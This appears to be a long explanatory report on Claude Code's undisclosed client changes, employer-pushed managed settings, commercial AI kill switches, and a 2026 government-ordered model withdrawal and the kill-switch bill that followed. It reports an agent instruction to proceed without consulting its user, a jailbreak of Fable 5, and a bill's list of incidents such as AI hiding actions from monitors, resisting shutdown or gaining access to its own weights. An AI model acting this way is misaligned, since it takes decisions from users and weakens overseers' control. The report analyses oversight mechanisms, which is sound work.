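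The complaint about release notes is harder to answer. Anthropic could have kept the lists and the encoding secret and still disclosed, in general terms, that Claude Code looks for signs of resale when it connects through another address. Even this would have had a drawback, because resellers would then have searched harder. Yet Anthropic's notes for 29 June, the date on Thereallo's copy of 2.1.196, announce that Remote Control no longer works when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points to another company's host. So the company was willing to tell users that the client inspected this variable when the inspection disabled a feature.

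The anti-abuse reason also doesn't explain the silence about the removal, because the encoding was already public by then and there was nothing left to protect. According to Penligent, the engineer expected the removal in a release on 1 July. Agentpedia says version 2.1.197 removed the marker, but Anthropic dates that version to 30 June, and its release note announces a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, without mentioning the marker. To find out which version first left it out, a user has to examine the program files.

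Users disagreed about the marker. In GitHub issue 72518, one user called it "covert environment fingerprinting" and demanded disclosure and consent. The top commenter in the most popular Reddit thread dismissed the concern, saying that ordinary software collects far more. Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest AI businesses, banned Claude Code over the marker, according to Malwarebytes.

### An instruction to proceed without asking

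The next change did affect the agent's behaviour. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* describes a week in which Claude Code kept starting work that its user had not approved. When Milco tried to find out why, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt. The paragraph told the model that it was "operating autonomously", that the user was not watching and could not answer questions, and that it should go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request. The model was to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

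A model's account of its own prompt is not reliable evidence, but Milco searched the program file and found the text there in two places. The paragraph therefore came in a release, but something else determines whether the client uses it. It was active on Milco's personal machine, while the agent on Milco's enterprise account reported that it did not have it. Milco guesses that Anthropic may be withholding the paragraph from enterprise accounts or running an A/B test, which gives different users different versions.

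Milco offers no evidence for either guess. The condition could equally be the model, the plan or a local setting. The enterprise half of the comparison rests on the agent's denial. The maintainer's reply to issue 62061 makes it plausible that Anthropic would test such a paragraph, but does not show that Anthropic tested this one.

The instruction makes sense for an overnight job, when an unanswered question can waste the whole night. But Milco worked in manual mode and wanted to answer questions. The client still showed its usual permission prompts, so the instruction didn't override any permission rules. It discouraged the model from asking what the user wanted. A permission prompt lets the user decide whether the agent may edit a file, but by then the agent has already chosen a plan.

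Milco responded with a counter-instruction in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that the client gives to the model. It states that the user is watching and that the agent must refer technical decisions back to the user. This may well work, but the model then has two conflicting instructions and could follow either.

Milco does not give a version or cite an announcement, so we cannot tell from the post when Anthropic added the paragraph or whether it has changed it since. Anthropic does announce some changes to the text it gives the model. On 1 May its release notes said that the client no longer attaches a reminder about malware to every file the model reads, because the reminder could cause needless refusals. On 8 July it announced that notices about background tasks now state that no human has given any input, which keeps the model from acting on approvals it has made up. An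 instruction not to consult the user seems to deserve a release note at least as much as either of these changes.

### The timer on unanswered questions

On 1 July 2026, the day after Thereallo's post, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, in which the agent could stop waiting for the user to answer a question. The model uses a tool called `AskUserQuestion` to ask the user a multiple-choice question in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build applications on the agent, distinguishes these clarifying questions from requests for permission. In such applications, both pause the work until an answer comes back.

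In the new version, a clarifying question expired after 60 seconds. The client then told the model that the user might be away from the keyboard and to use its best judgement. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* summarises an analysis of the program by the developer Olaf Alders, who found that the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. Until then, the dialog looked like any other question. If the user answered part of a longer question and then stepped away, the client submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

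The timer came in the release itself and was on by default. None of the 30 entries in the notes for 2.1.198 or the 24 in those for 2.1.199 mentioned it, although Anthropic has routinely listed changes to the same tool. Anthropic documented no way to turn the timer off. Users learned from one another about an environment variable, `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS`, that controlled it.

nocode.tech's headline overstates what happened. The timer did not apply to permission prompts, so it approved no actions. If the agent asked whether to deploy to a test server or the live one, and then guessed "live", a user in manual mode would still have had to approve the deployment command. But many teams have allowed such commands in advance or run the agent in bypass mode, as nocode.tech points out, and for them the question was the last chance to intervene. The site promotes no-code platforms as a safer alternative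 to coding agents, which gives it an interest in the argument, though the argument holds without the sales pitch.

Anthropic added the timer because users had complained about questions blocking long jobs, according to the engineer who wrote it. The engineer, who later apologised publicly, said colleagues had liked the change. The engineer had not designed the questions as a safety check but acknowledged that some people used them as one, and agreed that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) describes the same problem, with work sitting idle because a question appeared while the user was away.

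Cursor, a rival coding agent, had already tried something similar and given it up. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user of a mid-June build complained that questions timed out and broke the chat. The reply was that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically and would wait as long as necessary.

Claude Code users objected quickly. Aleksey Nogin opened issue 73125 on 2 July, and it drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. The next day Anthropic released version 2.1.200, which by default no longer continues when a question goes unanswered, and this time it put the change in the release notes. Users can still choose a time limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. According to *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, the client reads that choice only from the user's own settings file, so a downloaded project's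 settings cannot turn the timer on.

Alders objects that the timer's code is still in the program and that changing one value would bring it back. As he describes it, though, the default is part of the program, so Anthropic would apparently need another release to change it back, and outsiders could find the difference by comparing the files. Because the fix also came in a release, anyone who stayed on 2.1.198 or 2.1.199 kept the timer unless they had heard about the variable. A remote flag could have turned it off for most of them without an update.

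On 6 November, Anthropic added a more cautious option for unattended work, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`. With this setting, the client refuses any action that would otherwise wait for permission, and the agent carries on with the rest of the task. Three days later, Anthropic closed off `afkTimeoutMs`, an undocumented field that a program running Claude Code could set when it answered a question on the user's behalf. Both changes appear in the release notes.

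## Settings an employer sends to its developers' agents

Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can send settings to their developers' Claude Code clients through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic calls these *server-managed settings*. Claude Code asks the user before applying some of them, but it applies Anthropic's own feature flags, which also come from Anthropic's servers, without asking.

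### One change from start to finish

A company that wants a record of every file its developers' agents edit can use a *hook*, a shell command that the client runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that runs an audit script after each edit. An Owner or Primary Owner enters the hook on the managed settings page of Anthropic's web console and saves it. The console checks the entry against a description of the valid settings, but a failed check only changes the button's label to "Update with errors", and the owner can still save. The change applies to everyone in the organisation, because the console cannot yet target a smaller group.

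Clients that start after this fetch the hook at startup, and clients already running fetch it within an hour. In a terminal session, Claude Code then opens a dialog that describes the new settings. If the developer approves, the hook takes effect. For people who sign in with a company account, the client saves the approval and doesn't show the dialog again until the settings that need approval change or someone signs in with a different account. If the developer refuses, Claude Code closes rather than continuing with the old settings.

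The company can explain its reasons in an announcement that Claude Code shows at startup, or it can leave the announcement blank. PromptArmor, a security company, lists the announcement as an option in its *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool for writing these policies.

### What needs approval

| Claude Code asks first | Claude Code applies without asking |
|---|---|
| Hooks and other settings that run shell commands | The choice of model and how much effort it makes |
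| The programs that the sandbox runs | Switches for individual features and commands |
| Settings that weaken the sandbox or let its proxy read traffic | Limits, budgets and timeouts |
| A proxy, another address for the model, or a destination for telemetry | Display and accessibility options |
| Values that might turn telemetry back on | Values that turn telemetry off |
| | Instruction text for the model |

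The sandbox in the table limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Most entries in the left column could run code on the developer's machine, redirect its traffic or remove a protection. Before version 2.1.251, an employer could weaken the sandbox's isolation without the dialog. Nine versions later, Anthropic removed instruction text from the list of settings that require the dialog.

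Changes to permission rules don't need a developer's approval either. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, server-managed changes that need no approval apply at the next hourly check. An employer can therefore forbid a command for everyone without a dialog, which only restricts the agent, but it can also allow a command for everyone the same way. Developers can see the resulting rules by typing `/permissions`, but they may not think to check.

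### Instruction text

An employer can write standing instructions for the model in a setting called `claudeMd`. It works like the `CLAUDE.md` file that developers write for themselves, but it goes to the whole organisation. Until version 2.1.260, the client asked each developer to approve this text. Anthropic says the text no longer needs approval because it is an instruction for Claude, not a command that Claude Code runs, and the client still checks permissions for any tool the model uses while following it.

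That reasoning works for an instruction alone, since its wording cannot change the permission rules, but the employer also writes those rules. Sending the audit script as a hook opens the dialog. The employer could instead send an instruction to run the script after every edit, together with a rule that allows the script. Neither needs approval, and the client's permission check would find that the employer had already allowed the command. This is less reliable than a hook, which runs every time, because a model may not follow the instruction, but the developer's machine would run much the same command without the dialog that Anthropic considers necessary for a hook.

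Anthropic doesn't make a better argument for the change, which is that developers would stop reading frequent approval requests. A company may revise its instructions every week to name a new test command or a preferred library. If each revision opened a dialog that closed the program when a developer refused, developers would soon approve everything unread, including the hooks. Anthropic could have avoided this by removing the option to refuse while still notifying developers, for example with a message at startup that the company's instructions had changed.

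### Where the dialog does not appear

Some runs, such as a scheduled job that starts Claude Code from a script, have nobody present to answer a dialog. The client then applies the employer's settings without showing the dialog, for that run only. It does not record the settings as approved, so it shows the dialog in the next terminal session.

Anthropic also puts sessions in the chat panel of its VS Code extension and the Code tab of its desktop app in this category. Both normally have a person at the keyboard. A developer who works only in the VS Code panel could run the employer's hook every day and never see the dialog. The desktop app could presumably show the dialog, since its Code tab already warns the user when the client fails to fetch the employer's settings.

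When a terminal session can't show the dialog, Claude Code keeps the last settings the developer approved instead of applying the new ones, and asks next time.

The dialog also appears only for settings sent from a server. Employers can put the same policy in a file in a system folder, which the client reloads whenever it changes, or send it through device-management software, which the client checks every 30 minutes. Anthropic describes no approval step for these routes. The difference is reasonable, because anyone who can write to a system folder already has administrator rights on the machine and could run the audit script without Claude Code, while an owner using a web console might have no other access to the machine.

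Using two routes together can cause a change nobody intended. By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains at least one setting, and server-managed settings rank first. Suppose a company's device policy forbids the agent to read a folder of passwords, and an owner later saves one harmless preference in the console. Claude Code then ignores the device policy, with a few exceptions, and the rule about the passwords no longer applies. It shows no warning, although the `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. From version 2.1.242 on, administrators can set it to combine the sources instead.

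Removing a setting can also take longer than its owner expects. At startup, the client applies most of its cached settings before the server responds. If an owner deletes a policy, each machine keeps the stored copy until its next successful fetch, and a chosen model stays in place until the developer restarts the program. Claude Code holds back some stored values, such as proxies and login credentials, until the server confirms them. Otherwise, an outdated proxy setting could redirect the request meant to replace it.

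### When the fetch fails

The consequences of failing open depend on the setting. If a client starts without the audit hook, the company loses some records. If it starts without the rule against reading passwords, the agent can read them. To reduce these risks, Anthropic has the client wait up to five seconds for the policy before opening the session when a developer signs in at startup. If the fetch fails, terminal sessions display a warning that either the stored policy or no remote policy is in force, and any policy on the device still applies.

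An employer can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit at startup unless it has just fetched the policy. The client stores this setting with the others, so it also applies at the next startup. The hourly check still fails open, so a session that loses contact with the server keeps running.

If part of a policy is invalid, Claude Code reports an error, drops that part and applies the rest, so one typing error doesn't remove a company's other rules. For some settings, it falls back to a stricter value instead. If it can't use anything in the new policy, it normally keeps the stored copy.

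### The audit log

Anthropic records each change to an organisation's settings in an audit log. Each entry lists the type of action, the account and device that made it, and references to the old and new values. Companies can read the log through Anthropic's compliance interface or export it, after arranging access with their account team.

The log records what owners did in the console, so a security team could use it to find out who turned off a restriction and when. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to know why the agent's behavior changed, because the log belongs to the company and records changes to the policy, not when they reached each machine. Developers can set up a hook that logs edits to settings files on their own machine, but Claude Code does not run it when server-managed settings arrive or refresh. They can still check the current state with `/status` or `claude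 doctor`, which reports whether the last fetch worked.

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as a client-side control, not a security boundary, and recommends device-level policy where a company needs stronger enforcement.

### What a developer agrees to

On a company laptop, the employer hardly needs the consent that the dialog requests, because it owns the machine, pays for the account, and could install the same hook through device management without asking anyone. A developer who refuses can't use the agent, so one whose job depends on it will eventually have to approve. The approval shows that the developer had a chance to read the settings, but it would be weak evidence that the developer wanted them.

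An employer's settings arrive as a package, and the same package might contain a new hook and a new ban on reading passwords. If developers who refused the package could keep running the agent with the last approved settings, they could avoid the ban by objecting to the hook. Closing the program when they refuse prevents this, but it also makes refusal almost useless as a way to negotiate.

The choice matters more to a contractor who uses a client company's Claude account on a personal laptop. A hook would run the company's commands on the contractor's own machine, alongside private files and perhaps other clients' code. The contractor can refuse, which means losing one tool but keeping the company's script off the laptop.

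The dialog could also help if an intruder broke into an owner's account and tried to send a command to every developer in the organisation at once. A developer who sees an unfamiliar proxy in the dialog can close the program and call the security team. This protection depends on developers reading the dialog, and it doesn't cover sessions that skip the dialog. Anthropic advises companies to give owner roles only to trusted staff.

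### How Codex and Cline tell the user

OpenAI lets administrators send similar rules, called managed requirements, to Codex. Its June 2026 documentation doesn't describe an approval dialog. If a requirement conflicts with a user's own setting, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Users whose settings already comply get no message, which seems fair because nothing changes for them.

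The dialog is less necessary in Codex than in Claude Code, because most of Codex's requirements can only tighten the agent's controls. An administrator's rule about a command can forbid it or make Codex ask the user first, but cannot allow it. Codex also doesn't deliver the scripts that hooks run, so a company has to install those separately with its device-management software. But some requirements do more than tighten controls. For example, an administrator can require automatic review of the agent's actions and remove the user's option to approve them personally.

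According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex uses an unexpired stored copy of the requirements, if it has one, before it asks the server. Newly saved requirements therefore can't take effect immediately on every machine, although the same documentation says they apply "immediately" to the users they cover.

The evidence conflicts on what Codex does when it has no valid copy of the requirements and can't reach the server. According to the June documentation, it continues without them. According to a comment in an April copy of the source code OpenAI publishes for Codex, it refuses to load its configuration for Business and Enterprise accounts. A company that relies on these rules would do better to disconnect a test machine and see what happens.

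Administrators of Cline can also impose settings remotely. They can forbid "YOLO mode", in which the agent approves all its own actions, and connect every member's agent to a tool server that the member can't switch off. Cline says its settings for tool servers take effect immediately for the whole team, and doesn't mention any request for approval.

Cline marks some of these settings on the screen. When an organisation controls telemetry, Cline shows a lock beside the setting in its VS Code and JetBrains extensions. The lock stays visible to anyone who opens the settings page, whereas Claude Code's dialog disappears once the developer has answered it. But the lock doesn't interrupt anyone, so a member who never opens that page won't learn of the change. Administrators can also turn on telemetry for all members, a change for which Claude Code would ask the developer's permission. Cline's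 desktop app and command-line version ignore the organisation's telemetry setting, so two members of the same team can have different telemetry settings.

### Stop controls that employers can buy

An employer can use managed settings as kill switches for parts of an agent. In Claude Code, the employer can disable bypass mode, auto mode, background agents and Remote Control, and stop scheduled tasks. These settings are useful for turning off a function the company doesn't trust, but they are too slow to stop an agent that is already deleting a database, because a running client may not check for new settings for another hour.

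Security companies began selling faster controls in 2026. Straiker announced one on 4 August, which Shah (2026), in *The Agentic Kill Switch*, called the industry's first. CrowdStrike, whose faulty configuration file had crashed Windows computers worldwide in July 2024, announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said of companies building agents that "they never had the off button, and now they do", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, although Straiker had announced its control three months earlier. Two months before CrowdStrike's announcement, its product chief, AJ Shipley, had said that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) reported.

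CrowdStrike promised that a security team could end a misbehaving agent where it runs, stop it from starting again and cut off its access to the company network. But in the same announcement, it wrote that the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a server through which a company routes its AI traffic, and the endpoint is the developer's machine. In late November, CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, described a switch that cuts off access to chosen models and providers at the gateway, but selecting a type of agent there was still "coming soon".

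For a coding agent, losing access to the model is close to being switched off, but a command that is already running would continue. A script the agent had started could therefore finish deleting files. Blocking a provider also stops every other agent that reaches it through the gateway, so to stop one developer's malfunctioning agent, a company might have to interrupt all its developers who use that provider.

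Other products offer narrower controls. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend one agent or withdraw its access to particular tools and data, and JetStream Security's can disable one agent without disturbing other work. CrowdStrike's advantage is that many companies already run its monitoring software on their machines, which should let it stop an agent's process directly once that feature is ready.

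CrowdStrike requires an authorised administrator to trigger the switch and records every use in an audit trail. Its announcement doesn't mention a message to the developer whose agent stops. Asking the developer's permission first would defeat the purpose, but sending a message afterwards would take little effort. Without one, the developer may mistake the stop for a network fault and spend an hour trying to get the agent running again.

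### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that these products solve the easier problem. "The hard part isn't stopping an agent – it's knowing which one to stop", Parnes said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Parnes added that a company must also act in time and be able to prove afterwards what the agent did.

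PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that a harmful agent can be hard to spot because it uses a real employee's login, so its actions look authorised. The article cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent that goes beyond its job, while 38% said they require someone to approve such an action first and 24% said they only record it. The survey came before the 2026 kill switches, but a switch that an administrator has to trigger won't help a company that doesn't read its logs until the next morning.

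Automatic stopping removes the delay of waiting for a person to decide. TechRadar reports that a product from Trust3 AI can stop an agent when its security score falls below a set threshold. But dangerous sessions are probably rare, so even an accurate detector may flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and one in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong. In ten days, a detector that catches 99% of dangerous sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about one dangerous session and 100 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but a company with a similar proportion of false alarms might want a person to decide, despite the delay.

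Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. Companies are therefore combining ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. Stopping a coding agent on a known laptop is much simpler for an employer. Parnes's objection is strongest in this case, because the security team can disconnect the laptop without buying anything.

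CrowdStrike seems to accept much of this. At the conference where it launched the switch, CrowdStrike (2026) also announced software to recognise abnormal agent behaviour that breaks no rule, and a plan to buy Fiddler, whose tools record what agents did and why. In late November, CrowdStrike's product page still listed behavioural baselines for users and agents as "coming soon". These would help a security team notice when an agent behaves unusually.

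## Shutdowns ordered by government: the June 2026 withdrawal and the kill switch bills

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer because the US Commerce Department had restricted who could use them. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic cut off access on its servers, so it needed no switch in the Claude Code client.

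### How a restriction on foreigners stopped everyone

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

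The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said a caller at 1 p.m. Eastern time gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

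Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

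A vendor that can't tell permitted users from forbidden ones can only shut the product off for everyone. Anthropic could prepare for a narrower cut-off next time by recording its customers' nationality, but it would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Several accounts of the danger

Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy of the letter, wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official instead said that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Some reports also said that a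 China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company.

The government's reason for the shutdown determined what would end it. If the reason was a weak safeguard, Anthropic could repair it, and if it was foreign spies among its customers, Anthropic could screen customers more carefully. If the government needed time to protect its own computers, nothing Anthropic did would have helped.

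Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight that the company tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask.

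Officials were not persuaded. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This doesn't really address Anthropic's point, which was about what the jailbreak had unlocked rather than what the model could do at its best. But the official's worry was reasonable, because one harmless jailbreak doesn't show that the next will be harmless, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of abilities.

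### What users saw

| 12 June, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials demand that both models come down within 90 minutes, according to the Anthropic source |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| About 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works for one developer in Claude Code |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's service rejects the same developer's requests |

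The time of the announcement comes from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the status page, and is based on the assumption that the copy uses UTC. The last two times come from Willison, who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59.

Users therefore had about 70 minutes' warning at most, and only if they checked the status page. They might not have recognised the notice as a warning, because it described the suspension as already done. Anthropic had received the letter three and a half hours before it posted the notice. It was still arguing with officials that day and may have hoped to avoid the cut-off, but a developer about to start an overnight job would have wanted to know that the model might become unavailable.

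Anthropic explained the withdrawal well once the model was gone. The error message read "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." and linked to the company's statement. The Claude website also showed a note that the model was unavailable, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. In a separate notice, Amazon told customers who used the models through its cloud that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and that other models still worked. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves that notice.

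None of this necessarily helped someone whose agent was in the middle of a task. *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Government* (Rezvani, 2026) describes a late-night Claude Code session, with Fable 5 selected, that stopped while the agent was working on a product's code. Rezvani didn't recognise the error and first suspected a bad configuration, an expired token or a wrong address, then an ordinary outage, before finding out about the letter.

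When a coding agent loses its model, the files it has edited stay as they are. If a change requires edits to ten files and the agent has edited only six, the project may no longer run. Rezvani doesn't report any lost work, and developers who saw the recommendation could presumably continue with Opus 4.8, though another model might not finish the job the same way. An unattended agent with no fallback model would have sat idle until somebody noticed.

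The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, including in Claude Code.

By then Anthropic had changed Fable's safeguards. A new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users see a notice when Fable blocks a request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Developers who returned on 1 July found a model with the same name that refused more of their ordinary work. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reason.

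### Whether the Commerce Department had the authority

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis doubtful. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted foreign nationals of every country.

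The essay's more basic objection is that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which together with its design make up the working model. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

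The department's best reply is probably that a foreign lab could use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do that with a lot of work, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with a model a release.

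Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after June no developer could treat such a request as voluntary, even though an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration finalised a framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open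 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), by the same writer, pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Customers who build on an advanced model therefore can't look up what would cause the government to have it withdrawn.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would give the government a standing power with written limits. The 13 July draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could revise those definitions every year.

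The table compares the draft with the June letter and the European Union's AI Act, which takes a different approach to stopping AI systems.

| | June letter | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence gets the models | A "covered incident", such as loss of control or a disaster the developer did not intend | The judgement of the person overseeing the system |
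| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The person overseeing the system |
| What must be stoppable | Foreign nationals' access to two models | The model's answers, one account, all user access, or the whole system | Each high-risk system |
| Telling users | No known duty | Notice of the order and its likely effects, as far as practicable | No duty in this article |
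| Status | Lifted 30 June 2026 | Introduced; in committee in late August 2026 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill is in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first.

The draft counts four kinds of event as covered incidents: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from its monitors, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario". It excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident has already occurred before issuing any order.

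The draft bill would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and officials feared what attackers might do with it later. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, which the bill's supporters cite, is closer to what the bill covers. The main kind of testing the bill exempts is red-teaming, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs.

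The definition of loss of control is much looser, covering any scenario in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft gives serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. Coding agents misread their instructions fairly often, and an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a project might meet this definition. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which ought to rule out a national shutdown over a deleted branch. However, the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

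A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The draft requires a report to Congress but sets no expiration date for an order.

Users would have somewhat more protection than the law gave them in June. The company would have to tell them about the order and its effect on them "as soon as practicable", though this would not give them time to save work before the model stopped. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider gentler measures, including slowing a model down, disabling a single capability, or moving operations to a backup or an earlier version. A planned move to an older model would have spared Rezvani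 an evening of checking tokens and configurations.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives control to the people overseeing a system. Companies that build high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, must design them so that these people can intervene or press a "stop" button or similar control. The system must then halt in a safe state.

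The requirement for a safe state addresses a problem that the June withdrawal left users to solve. A system that sorts job applications might finish the current one, record where it stopped and leave the rest for a person. A coding agent built to the same standard could finish or undo its current set of edits before stopping. But most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories, so the article doesn't require this of them.

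The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The case for acting first

A government may know things that a developer doesn't, such as which foreign agencies are trying to reach a model or how badly defended the banks are. The developer loses money while its product is down and may overestimate its own safeguards. One source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting for a successful attack, whereas a mistaken shutdown can be reversed in a few weeks, as this one was.

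Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its protest against the order, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" but also accepts the need for some oversight.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a shutdown would prevent an attack, since attackers might use another model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a shutdown costs customers $100 million and would reliably prevent an attack that would cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of that attack exceeds 1%. But if attackers could use another model in nine cases out of ten, the shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the expected harm, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 10%.

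Anthropic used its tests of rival models to argue about this second number. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) similarly argues that the policy as a whole was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The official who thought no other model was comparable to Mythos was in effect denying that attackers had a substitute. If they had none, a shutdown on fairly weak evidence could still be justified, at least until rivals caught up.

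### Disrupted services and misplaced trust

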